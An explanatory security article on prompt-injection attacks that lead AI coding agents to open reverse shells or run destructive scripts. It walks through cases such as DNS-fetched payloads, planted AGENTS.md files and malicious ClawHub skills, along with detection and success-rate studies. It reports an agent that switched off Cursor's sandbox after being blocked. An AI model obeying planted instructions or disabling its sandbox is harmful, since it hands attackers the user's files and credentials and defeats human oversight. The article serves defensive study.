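# Reverse shells and destructive scripts run by compromised AI agents: attack patterns and detection

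## What are a compromised agent, a reverse shell and a destructive script?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). Programmers use agents to write code, install software and run tests, and much of that work needs the shell. A compromised agent is one whose actions serve an attacker. If the agent can run commands on a real machine with real files, then in effect the attacker can too.

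The attacker can use that access to open a reverse shell, which gives them a live command session on the victim's machine, or to run a destructive script, which deletes, overwrites or encrypts the victim's data. Both techniques are much older than AI agents, but agents change how the payload (the command, script or program that does the attacker's work) gets onto the machine and who appears to have run it.

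### The agent loop and its permissions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent's software sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as opening a file. The software opens the file and adds its text to the model's input. The model plans again and writes the next tool call, perhaps to run the tests, and the software adds the output to the model's input too. This continues until the model judges the task finished.

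The model only writes text, and an ordinary program on the developer's machine runs some of that text as commands. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, an account of attacks that the company's researchers presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, adds that an agent will probably take a different path each time it is given the same request. Nobody can list in advance exactly which commands an agent will run for a given task.

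An agent's commands normally run with the permissions of the user who started the agent, because a program inherits the user account of the program that launched it. If a developer opens an editor, the editor starts an agent and the agent starts a shell, then that shell can read and delete whatever the developer can. This often includes access to other machines, since keys for servers and cloud accounts are commonly stored in files in the developer's home folder. Unless the agent is confined, the usual access rules therefore do little against a hostile command, because the operating system treats it as the user's own. For agents that work unsupervised, NVIDIA recommends a separate virtual machine with limited network access, and it rates containers on the developer's own machine as a weaker substitute.

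Coding agents often ask a person to approve a potentially dangerous action before they carry it out, according to *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a security analysis of eight coding agents. Developers frequently turn on auto-approval, which removes this step, because the requests slow them down.

### How an agent comes to serve an attacker

Agents are most commonly compromised through prompt injection. A model receives its system prompt (its standing instructions), the user's request and the contents of files and web pages as one long text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content. In direct prompt injection, as Lee and colleagues define it, the attacker adds instructions to the user's input or the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in outside content that an agent may read, such as a web page, a document or a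 bug report, and so needs no access to the victim's machine.

Some products direct their agents to such content. NVIDIA's researchers found that the system prompt of Cursor, an AI code editor, encouraged the agent to consult a project's issues and pull requests (bug reports and proposed changes). Any outsider can write these on a public project.

Rule files, in which developers store standing preferences for their agent, are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. Lee and colleagues class a malicious rule file as direct injection, since the agent's software inserts its text into every request. But the attacker may still be a stranger, because developers download rule files from public collections. All eight agents in the study accepted instructions from rule files, and seven did not notify the user. The researchers also got instructions in through stored memory in one of the three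 agents that had this feature, and through descriptions of add-on tools in all eight.

An attacker can also tamper with the product itself, as happened to the Amazon Q coding assistant in 2025, or publish a malicious add-on that runs its own code.

An agent can also run a harmful command without an attacker's involvement. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a report on Cursor's user forum of an agent that tried to delete everything on a computer during normal use. An investigator could not have determined from the command alone whether the agent was compromised or had made a mistake.

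### What a reverse shell consists of

In an ordinary remote login, an administrator runs a program on her own machine that connects to a server. The server, which listens for connections on a numbered port, checks her key or password and gives her a shell. Her machine opens the connection, and the server runs the commands she types.

*GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types*, the documentation for AWS's cloud threat detector, defines a reverse shell as a shell session on a connection that the target opens to the attacker. The attacker's machine listens for that connection.

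The direction of the connection matters because firewalls treat incoming and outgoing traffic differently. Bucher and Bernát's *Overview of reverse shell techniques* contrasts the reverse shell with a bind shell, where the victim's machine opens a port and the attacker connects to it. Firewalls commonly drop unsolicited incoming connections. Many routers also use network address translation, which lets the machines behind the router share one public address, so an unexpected incoming connection has no particular machine to go to. Neither obstacle stops outgoing connections by default. A developer's machine has to reach websites, code repositories and package servers, so the default rules let it connect out, and once a connection exists, data flows both ways. If an organisation restricts outgoing traffic to approved destinations, a connection to an unknown server fails.

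A reverse shell has three parts, which Google Cloud's *Reverse Shell*, a page about one of the company's security alerts, fits into a single line about a process with "stream redirection to a remote connected socket":

- **A command interpreter.** This is usually a shell, such as Bash on Linux or PowerShell on Windows. A programming language that can start other programs will also do.
- **A network connection.** The program holds its end of the connection as a socket, the operating system's handle for network traffic.
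- **Input and output joined to that connection.** A command-line program has one stream for input, one for output and one for error messages. In a terminal window these lead to the keyboard and the screen. In a reverse shell they lead to the socket, so the attacker's typing arrives as if from the keyboard and the results travel back.

The combination of its parts distinguishes a reverse shell from normal activity, because each part is common on its own. Terminals start shells, package managers open connections, and scripts redirect output all the time. Bucher and Bernát concentrate on reverse shells made entirely from tools in a standard Linux installation, so the attacker may not need to bring in any malicious program.

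Even the combination can be legitimate. When an agent uses a model hosted by a cloud provider, the user's machine opens a connection to a remote server, which sends tool calls back over it. A local shell runs the commands, and the output returns the same way. This is very similar in outline to a reverse shell, except that the user wanted it.

A reverse shell lets the attacker look around the system and decide what to do next, with the permissions of whoever started the agent. It does not damage data by itself.

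### What a destructive script does

A destructive script, which may be a single line, damages whatever its author chose in advance, so no attacker needs to be connected while it runs. How much the victim can recover depends mostly on how the script does the damage.

Deletion is the mildest form of destruction. MITRE's *Data Destruction* (2019), an entry in the American non-profit's catalogue of attacker techniques, notes that the standard deletion commands (rm on Linux and macOS, del on Windows) often remove only the pointers to a file. The operating system then treats the space as free, but the contents stay there until something else overwrites them. A forensic specialist can sometimes recover them if people stop using the machine quickly. However, many solid-state drives clear freed space on their own, so recovery is unreliable.

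Overwriting replaces a file's contents, usually with random data or zeros, and generally leaves nothing to recover. It takes longer because the program has to write to every file, so some attackers overwrite only part of the data. According to MITRE, the malware used in attacks on Poland in 2025 wrote only 16 bytes at a time to save time, overwriting tiny files completely and larger ones in part.

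Encryption makes the contents unreadable without a key. Extortionists use it because it is the only method they can reverse at will. If the attacker never saved the key, the victim has lost the data as surely as if the attacker had overwritten it.

On a local machine, the user's permissions limit what a compromised agent, a reverse shell or a destructive script can do. MITRE's entry includes Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through the npm collection of JavaScript packages in 2025. Without administrator rights, it could overwrite and delete every file in the victim's home folder that the victim could change. Most people keep their work in their home folder.

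A script that holds the user's cloud credentials can have the provider's systems delete stored files, databases, machine images or whole servers, without changing anything on the local disk. It can also cause the deletion indirectly by editing the rule that sets how long a storage area keeps its contents, so that the provider deletes everything automatically. The victim cannot send a forensic specialist to examine the provider's disks, so recovery depends on copies or retention settings that existed beforehand. MITRE advises keeping backups off the system and protecting them separately. Separate protection matters a good deal with agents, because a user's agent can delete any backup that the user can.

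### Copied commands, composed commands and unexamined scripts

A payload can pass through an agent in three ways, and they differ in where a defender could have seen it beforehand.

In a **copied command** attack, the attacker's text contains the command and the agent repeats it. NVIDIA's researchers built a fake software project and planted an issue that gave a command for reproducing a supposed bug. They then asked the demonstration version of Anthropic's Computer Use Agent, which operates a computer by looking at the screen, to help with the project's open issues. The agent read the command from a screenshot and ran it, which gave the researchers a reverse shell. The hostile command appears in both the issue and the tool call, so a filter can catch it in either place.

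With a **composed command**, the attacker only describes what should happen and the agent works out how. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 314 attacks this way. They started from an open collection of commands that security teams use to test their own defences, each with a short description, and planted only the descriptions in a rule file. Different agents can write different commands for the same description, so the researchers matched results by meaning as well as by exact text. Searching the rule file for known malicious commands would find nothing, because the command does not exist until the agent writes it into a tool call. This method partly overlaps with copying, since some descriptions specify the program to use and the folder to use it on.

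An **unexamined script** is one the agent runs without reading. When NVIDIA's researchers tried their planted issue on Cursor, the agent recognised that the command would download and run remote code, warned the user and refused. The researchers then proposed a change that added a new package to the project. When asked to review the proposed changes, the same agent installed the project's packages so that it could test the changes, and the new package opened a reverse shell during installation. A person asked to approve the tool call would have seen a routine install command, and the payload became visible only in what the machine did next.

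NVIDIA demonstrated these attacks on a project its own staff set up and gave no count of attempts, so the tests show that the attacks can work but not how often they do. Like agents, human developers routinely run code they haven't read, for example when they install packages.

### Where the two patterns sit in ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue sorts attacker behaviour into tactics, which are aims, and techniques, which are ways of pursuing them. A destructive script falls under the Impact tactic, which covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data.

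A reverse shell falls under two MITRE tactics. Its connection belongs to Command and Control, which MITRE defines as communicating with compromised systems to control them. The interpreter at the victim's end belongs to Execution, under a technique that covers the abuse of shells and scripting languages generally. An alert about a reverse shell may therefore carry either label, depending on which part triggered it.

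| What happens | ATT&CK technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| A shell or script runs the attacker's commands | Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Execution |
| Commands and results travel inside web or similar traffic | Application Layer Protocol (T1071) | Command and Control |
| The attacker brings in further tools | Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105) | Command and Control |
| A script deletes or overwrites files or cloud resources | Data Destruction (T1485) | Impact |
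| A script encrypts files | Data Encrypted for Impact (T1486) | Impact |
| A script wipes raw disk contents or the structures needed to start the machine | Disk Wipe (T1561) | Impact |
| A script removes backups or recovery functions | Inhibit System Recovery (T1490) | Impact |

These labels describe what happened on the machine, not whom the agent was working for. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2017, still updated) includes among its examples a breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruder told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a reverse shell. Nobody had compromised that agent; it was working for its own user, who was the attacker.

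*AI Agent*, an entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how an attacker can control a compromised agent. The attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent on the victim's machine fetch commands and run them with its own tools, and can keep control by altering the agent's configuration or poisoning its stored context. This gives the attacker remote control without connecting a shell to a socket, because the agent fetches and runs the commands through its ordinary tool calls.

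## How does an attacker's text become a command on a host?

Planted text takes effect only when an agent reads it and responds with a tool call. A person, an automatic check, or a setting that skips approval must let that call through. The operating system then starts a process, which may start others. The model receives the planted text, its own tool call and any output. The user sees the tool call if the agent prompts for approval. Security software on the machine monitors processes, files and connections, but usually not the text that led to them. Most of the attacks below worked because the hostile part was not visible to the person, model or software that might have stopped it.

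### A setup error that ended in a reverse shell

0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI products, published a demonstration in June 2026 that follows this path from end to end. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked whether an attacker who controls only a public code repository could run commands on the computer of anyone who opens it with Claude Code. They built a repository for an invented deployment tool, and three things in it mattered:

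- **Setup notes.** These listed two routine steps: install the required packages, then run an initialisation command.
- **A package that refused to start.** Until someone had run the initialisation command, the package stopped with an error message that named the command. Many honest packages behave the same way.
- **A setup script.** The initialisation command started this script, which looked up a DNS record and ran the answer as a command.

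Programs use DNS, the internet's directory, to turn a name such as a website's into a numerical address. A domain's owner can also publish free text there in a TXT record. Hall and Engelbrecht put the payload in a TXT record on a domain they controlled. They encoded it, so the readable reverse shell command did not appear in a file or in network traffic.

The developer in the demonstration gave Claude Code the repository and asked it to get the project running. The table shows what happened next. Its last column lists what an operating system exposes to monitoring software in general, since Hall and Engelbrecht did not test a particular product.

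| Step | What the model sees | What the developer sees | What security software can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the setup notes | The full text | The agent's progress messages | A program reading project files |
| The agent installs the packages | The install command and its output | A routine install command | A package installer downloading files |
| The agent tries the tool, which fails | The error message, with the command that fixes it | An ordinary setup error | A program that exits with an error |
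| The agent runs the command from the error message | The command it wrote | The same command, perhaps with a request for approval | A program starting a shell |
| The script looks up the record and runs the answer | Nothing | Nothing | A DNS lookup, then another shell |
| The reverse shell connects to the attacker | A message that the environment is ready | The same message | A shell with an outgoing connection |

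The setup script printed one status line when it began and another when it finished. By then the attacker had an interactive shell under the developer's account. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that such a shell can read the access keys, including those for Anthropic, AWS and GitHub, that developers often keep in environment variables (settings that every program in a session inherits). The attacker could also install something to get back in later.

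Hall and Engelbrecht give no count of attempts, so their demonstration shows that the chain can work, but not how often. They also do not say which permission mode Claude Code was in. They write that nobody had to approve a suspicious command, which would be true whether the agent approved its own commands or a person approved the initialisation command because it looked harmless.

### Why the agent never evaluated the payload

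Claude Code's tool call contained only the initialisation command. The payload arrived from DNS after that command had started, and it ran in a later process in the chain. The payload's text never entered the model's input, so the model could not refuse it.

If the model had opened the setup script first, it would have found the instruction to fetch some text and run it, though not the text itself. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore seem to overstate their case when they describe the repository as free of malicious code and write that no scanner would ever catch the attack. A script that runs whatever an outside server returns is suspicious even if the returned text is harmless, and a scanner can have a rule for that. The rule would produce many false positives, however, because many legitimate projects tell their users to install software by downloading a script and running it immediately.

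Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing the scripts is feasible because they are on the disk, but fetched content is harder to preview. An attacker can change a DNS record at any moment, so the preview protects the user only if the agent then runs the exact copy it displayed rather than fetching a new one.

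The same property makes an attack harder to investigate, because the attacker can replace the payload by editing one record, without changing the repository's history. An investigator who downloads the repository a week later will find the script that fetched the payload, but may not find the payload that ran. Identifying that payload requires data captured on the victim's machine or network at the time of the attack.

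### When the safety check examines the program and approves it

In the 0DIN case, nobody had the payload available to inspect. But Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published a demonstration on 8 July 2026 in which the hostile program was in the repository and the agent inspected it before running it.

They tested Claude Code in its auto-mode and OpenAI's coding agent Codex in its auto-review mode. In both modes, an AI classifier makes some of the decisions that a person otherwise would. Claude Code runs commands that the classifier classifies as safe and asks the user about the rest. In Codex, the classifier reviews requests that would normally wait for a person, such as a command that needs more access than the sandbox (a confined area for running programs) allows. Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes as safer alternatives to turning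 approval off.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library that looks up geographic coordinates, and added several files. One was a script that appeared to run well-known code-checking tools but also launched a compiled program containing the payload. Harmless source code stored next to the program appeared to belong to it. The project's documentation presented the script as the usual security check. Nothing in geopy's own code called any of the added files, so using the library would not have run them.

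Then the researchers asked each agent to perform security testing on the library. The agent read the documentation, found the script, examined the program, concluded that it was safe and ran the script without asking the user. In some runs it skipped the script and launched the program directly. Running the script seemed like part of careful testing because the documentation made it a plausible way to do what the user had requested.

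Milanov and Khlaaf developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it then worked unchanged against Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and, in Codex, GPT-5.5. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official version of geopy, and in others Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both ran it anyway. Nothing required them to stop when they found this evidence. A fixed rule against running compiled programs from a repository under review would have blocked the attack without requiring any judgement about this particular program.

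The researchers write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they give no rate. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence on frequency because they counted outcomes over hundreds of planted instructions. The demonstration ended once the program was running and did not include an attempt to escape a sandbox, although Milanov and Khlaaf cite two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox, published in 2026, as a reason not to depend on one. The attack works only if the victim has switched on the autonomous mode. The Hacker News (2026) describes both test set-ups as standard installations with that mode enabled.

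Milanov and Khlaaf conclude that an agent should not take in untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code or access a security-critical environment. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, interviewed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, agrees that no model update will stop agents from mistaking planted text for instructions. But he rejects the suggestion that agents are therefore unfit for defensive work. He blames the practice of giving one process untrusted data, command execution and a sensitive environment, with only a classifier as a guardrail.

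The two positions are closer than they sound. Mahammadli would keep the agent but separate its powers, while Milanov and Khlaaf think either power is already too much when combined with untrusted data. For a defender, the practical disagreement is how far to trust that separation. The demonstration gives little help with this because it ended before any escape attempt.

### Blunt instructions and ordinary tasks

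NVIDIA's tests on Cursor, a year earlier, suggest why attackers would go to such trouble. In two tests, the researchers tried to get a downloaded PowerShell script to run on the developer's Windows machine. Cursor refused when the download command was in a planted issue, but not when it was in the installation code of a newly added package.

The tests assumed that the developer had turned on Cursor's auto-run feature. NVIDIA notes that companies can disable auto-run or restrict it to an approved list of commands. The list would help against the issue but less against the package, because most developers would want to approve their package installer, which ran the payload.

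In 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java programmers, hid text in the project that told AI agents to delete its tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, while some other agents did not. Checking where the code came from would not have helped, because the maintainer was the project's legitimate owner.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to write any instructions. Many websites now publish a file named llms.txt, which describes the site for AI agents and may include installation commands. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers collected 8,265 such files from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found references to unregistered packages or domain names in 120 of them. The researchers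 registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that sent a signal when installed. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The agents that installed the packages included Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This experiment ran on live company systems, so it gives better evidence of real working habits than a staged repository can. At least one outsider has used the same idea maliciously. Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu* describes an install command in clerk.com's llms.txt file that pointed to an unregistered package, whose name the outsider registered and used to distribute real malware. Clerk has since corrected the file, and nobody knows whether the malware infected anyone. To security software, an agent that follows such a file looks like a developer installing a package from the usual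 place.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents look for a rule file in the folder where they start. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. In October 2026, a security company reported detecting a malicious rule file on a customer's computer.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes a routine alert. The company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious, before any hostile code ran. The researchers traced the install instruction to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to resemble ordinary engineering notes.

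Nobody could establish how the file had got there. The researchers suspect that a website saved it. Browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click from the user, and the researchers built a page that did so. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer checked the demonstration with a harmless file. The route therefore exists, but it is only a guess that this attacker used it. Operating systems have long asked for confirmation before they run a program from the internet, but they do not ask about a text file because it cannot run on its own.

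Forever Security then tried the customer's file on Codex, and Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports the results. When the researchers opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package named in the file. It complied in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, also ran the attacker's command. Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not have restored the original settings.

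Claude Code was harder to fool, and a different attack worked on it. The researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md file that asked the agent to change a setting so that its requests to Anthropic's model would go to their server instead. Claude Code did this in about 50% of attempts. Each request carries the login token that keeps the user signed in, and the researchers used a captured token to take over the account without running any code on the machine. When Claude Code next started in that folder, their server could also answer in the model's place and send it commands to run. This resembles MITRE's AI Agent entry, where an attacker controls a machine through the agent's normal tool calls.

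The two percentages are not directly comparable because the attacks and outcomes differ. The researchers ran code within the same session in about a fifth of the Claude Code tests, which is a closer match to the Codex figure. Forever Security sells software that monitors agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The attack depended on where the user started the agent. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. About half of Forever Security's customers had run a coding agent in Downloads, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code from that folder. The company's customers are not a random sample, but any organisation can check its own logs for this habit.

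### Malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's registry

The largest body of evidence from real attacks concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular early in 2026. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of written instructions and sometimes code. They download most skills from ClawHub, a public registry. An installed skill has whatever access the agent has. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that publishing a skill required only a single instruction file and an account more than a week old.

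Koi, a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count to 824. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, a different team had already counted at least 1,184 malicious skills from only twelve accounts by 5 February. The totals may differ because the teams counted different things.

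According to Koi, most of these skills tricked the user rather than hijacking the agent. Their documentation listed a fake prerequisite and told the reader to download a program or paste a command into a terminal. The program then stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same sort of prerequisite as an instruction to the agent. Both accounts can be right, since the user and the agent read the same file. The process ancestry shows which of them ran the command. The hostile process descends from the agent if the agent obeyed the instruction, and from a terminal window if a person pasted the command, in which case the agent was never compromised.

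Two skills are much closer to the 0DIN demonstration. They were presented as tools for searching Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, and their code appeared to do that. Far down in the code, however, the search function also contacted the attacker's server and ran whatever the server returned. When Koi's researchers queried the server, it returned a reverse shell command. A user who reviewed the installation steps would have found nothing wrong, because the payload arrived only when someone used the skill for its stated purpose. Koi's report doesn't identify any victims of these two skills.

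Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* is weaker evidence, although its subtitle mentions reverse shells. The attack it describes fetched a second script from a server, and on Windows it probably ended in a program that steals data. The report's download and installation counts are more useful. Users had downloaded the first version of the skill 7,743 times before ClawHub removed it on 3 February. Later that day Snyk found a renamed copy, which soon had nearly 100 installations. The download count doesn't measure infections, because the victim still had to follow the instructions.

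Run-time fetching made these campaigns hard to clean up. Unit 42 reports that attackers kept the installation command on public text-sharing sites, where they could replace the payload without changing the skill that ClawHub had published and perhaps already scanned. ClawHub added two forms of automatic screening after the first reports, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills available for download between February and May 2026. Two of them used the old prerequisite method, and ClawHub's screening had passed one and given no verdict on the other. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

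Those five may only be the ones somebody looked for. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared three scanners whose verdicts ClawHub displays and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all covered. Two people with experience in software security also labeled a sample of 180 skills, and the scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the ones they thought deserved a flag. The labels covered any concern serious enough for a person to review, which is broader than malware, so the scanners may do better on outright malicious skills. Feedback from other users offered little protection either, since more than three quarters of the skills had neither a star nor a comment.

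Koi, Snyk and Unit 42 describe theft, financial fraud and remote control. None of the three describes a skill that deleted a victim's data.

### What each attack needed

Attackers have used some of these methods on real users, for example in the tampered 2025 release of the Amazon Q coding assistant. Other methods have worked only for researchers.

| Case | Setting | What ran | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
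| ClawHavoc skills (Koi) | In the wild | Programs that steal passwords and wallets | A person or agent that followed the fake prerequisite |
| Polymarket skills (Koi) | In the wild, no known victim | A reverse shell, fetched at run time | Normal use of an installed skill |
| Planted AGENTS.md (Forever Security) | In the wild | Nothing, because security software stopped the installation | An agent started in a trusted Downloads folder |
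| Unregistered packages (TechRadar) | Experiment on live company systems | Harmless packages that sent a signal | An agent with permission to install packages |
| Setup error (Hall and Engelbrecht) | Demonstration | A reverse shell, fetched at run time | A request to set up an unfamiliar project; permission mode not stated |
| Geopy review (AI Now Institute) | Demonstration | A hostile program | Auto-mode or auto-review; no folder-trust prompt |
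| Package in a proposed change (NVIDIA) | Demonstration | A reverse shell | Cursor's auto-run |

Turning off auto-approval, which the table lists as a requirement, would help in some of these cases, but a person might still approve the harmful command. In the geopy review, the person would have been asked to approve running the project's security script moments after requesting security testing. In the 0DIN case, the request would have been for the command in the setup notes that everyone was meant to run. Someone who approves dozens of such requests a day has little reason to question either one.

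Forever Security found that a single keypress could approve an attacker's command in Cursor's built-in browser, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). A web page hid the command for the agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent asked to run it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the attempt, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, though nothing on the page had told it to. The attack did not work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October 2026.

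Folder trust has a similar weakness. Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's reports about their built-in browsers because the user must first accept a prompt to trust the project folder. Gal Weizman, a researcher at Forever Security, replies that everyone accepts, since a coding agent is unusable in a folder it doesn't trust. This is especially a problem in the Downloads folder, because the user can judge only the files present when they accept the prompt, but the trust also covers every file that arrives later.

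## How often did agents run hostile commands in experiments?

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. In the main experiments of 2025, the rate was often above 50%. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks in July 2026, the rate was below 1%. Models have become harder to fool, but the difference between these figures doesn't measure how much harder, because the experiments used different attacks and counted successes differently.

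### Planted descriptions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

The largest set of 2025 results comes from AIShellJack, the automated test system that Liu and colleagues built around their 314 planted descriptions. The descriptions cover 70 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. In each test, the system put one description into a rule file, opened a small open-source project in the editor and asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules. The researchers turned on auto-approval and let the agent run any command. They ran each test once, with a three-minute limit.

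With Cursor in Auto mode, where the editor chooses the model, the success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five projects. On one of those projects, the researchers also tried two specific models in both Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant:

| Editor and model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the paper's text, 73.9% in one of its tables |
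| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The same model was easier to attack in Cursor than in Copilot, so the software around the model must have made a difference. A low rate of hostile commands doesn't always mean the agent noticed the attack. In Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 44.9% of runs contained only ordinary development commands. In those runs, the model may have recognised a suspicious instruction or just continued with the user's task.

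A program decided whether each attack had succeeded. It compared the commands that the agent ran with the command that the planted description stood for. It split both into tokens (roughly, words), treated 26 pairs such as "python" and "python3" as equivalent, and calculated

r = matching tokens ÷ tokens in the expected command.

The attack counted as a success if r was at least 0.2, or if any match was not on a list of routine set-up commands. This standard is loose, because an agent can match a fifth of a command without achieving its purpose.

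Two of the researchers therefore checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand. The program had judged 99.1% of them correctly, and 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. If the same share held everywhere, between 60% and 75% of attacks in Cursor's Auto mode would have run in full. Each test was run only once, and an agent that obeyed an instruction once might ignore it the next time. This makes the result for any one payload less reliable than the overall rates, which average over hundreds of payloads.

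The rates also depend on how the researchers framed the planted text. In a smaller experiment with 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 attacks worked when they varied the user's request, but between 0 and 19 worked when they varied the text around the planted description. The 84% figure therefore applies to one effective framing. A careless attacker would have done much worse. A skilled one might have done better, since the researchers did little to disguise what they were asking for.

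### One success in up to 18 trials

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents would open a real reverse shell. They built simple agents around 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each agent access to a terminal. The attack was an instruction to decode a program and run it. If the agent complied, the program connected to a second virtual machine, which served as the attacker's computer. The researchers counted an attack as successful only when that connection arrived.

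When the attacker gave the instruction to the agent directly, 17 of the 18 models followed it at least once. Five of the 17 identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway. In another version, an innocent user asked a question, and the agent searched a collection of documents for the answer. One document contained the same instruction in hidden text, and 15 models ran the payload. All 15 also answered the question correctly, so the user would have had no reason to suspect anything.

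These counts represent 94% and 83% of models, not of attempts, although the paper's abstract presents them as success rates. The researchers wrote six versions of the malicious prompt, tried each up to three times, and called a model vulnerable if any of those trials, at most 18, succeeded. A model that obeyed only one time in ten would have about an 85% chance (1 − 0.9^18) of being called vulnerable over 18 independent trials.

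The true rates were probably well above one in ten. The most effective of the six prompts had a success rate of 77.8% in the hidden-text attack. But Lupinacci and colleagues count each prompt once per model in this calculation, however many times they ran it, so even this figure may leave out some failures.

### Did it matter what the payload did?

In the AIShellJack tests, agents were about as willing to destroy data as to open a reverse shell. In Cursor's Auto mode, 83 of 100 tests in ATT&CK's Impact category succeeded, compared with 68 of 85 (80%) in Command and Control.

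Even this small gap comes from a single project. The researchers tried 20 Impact payloads and 17 Command and Control payloads on each of the five projects. On one of the Python projects, only 8 of the 17 Command and Control attacks worked. Without that project, Command and Control would have had the higher success rate, 88% against 83%.

Both categories also cover more than these two patterns, and Liu and colleagues give no separate rate for reverse shells or for deletion. The shell in a reverse shell belongs to a third category, Execution, where 113 of 150 tests succeeded. The category totals add up to 382 rather than 314, so some payloads count in more than one category.

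Lupinacci and colleagues made a more direct comparison, though only in preliminary tests. They replaced the reverse shell with a program that used up the machine's computing resources and made no network connection, and they saw no qualitative difference in how the agents behaved or how well the attack worked. This is unsurprising because the model received the payload as a long encoded string to decode and run. The encoding hid what the program would do, so one that deleted files would have looked the same.

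This result cannot be extended to composed commands, where the model has to write the deletion itself and so has a chance to recognise it. The researchers also give no counts for the comparison, and a program that uses up computing resources is only a rough substitute for one that destroys data.

When the model can see what it is being asked to do, an attack's success seems to depend heavily on the attacker's goal. *CARI* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 61.3% on Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.7% on Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attempts to change file permissions or add a fake login key failed every time on both products, while attempts to install an untrusted package succeeded in at least 93.3% of cases and attempts to clear the agent's own history always succeeded. Clearing the history is the closest of these to a destructive script, and it particularly hampers investigators,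 who may need the history to find out what happened.

### Requests that come from another agent

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One may read web pages while another runs code, and an orchestrator (usually another agent) decides which of them acts next. An attacker who can reach only the agent that reads web pages may still get a command to the one that runs code.

Lupinacci and colleagues tested the attack with two agents. One could read the poisoned document but had no terminal, and the other had a terminal and took its instructions from the first. All 18 models ran the payload, including the three that had resisted the same document when working alone. The researchers conclude that models are more likely to comply with requests from other agents than with requests from people or documents.

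The experiment's design may partly explain this. The second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, and it never saw the document they came from, so a person in its place would also have had little information for judging them.

The researchers repeated the attacks on three of the models with more limited tools. When the second agent had only a tool for testing network connections, it carried out the part of the request that fitted the tool and ignored the hostile part. But the single agents still ran the payload, and a more flexible tool let the attack succeed on all three models in every arrangement. Replacing the terminal with a short list of tools is therefore safe only if none of those tools can be made to start another program.

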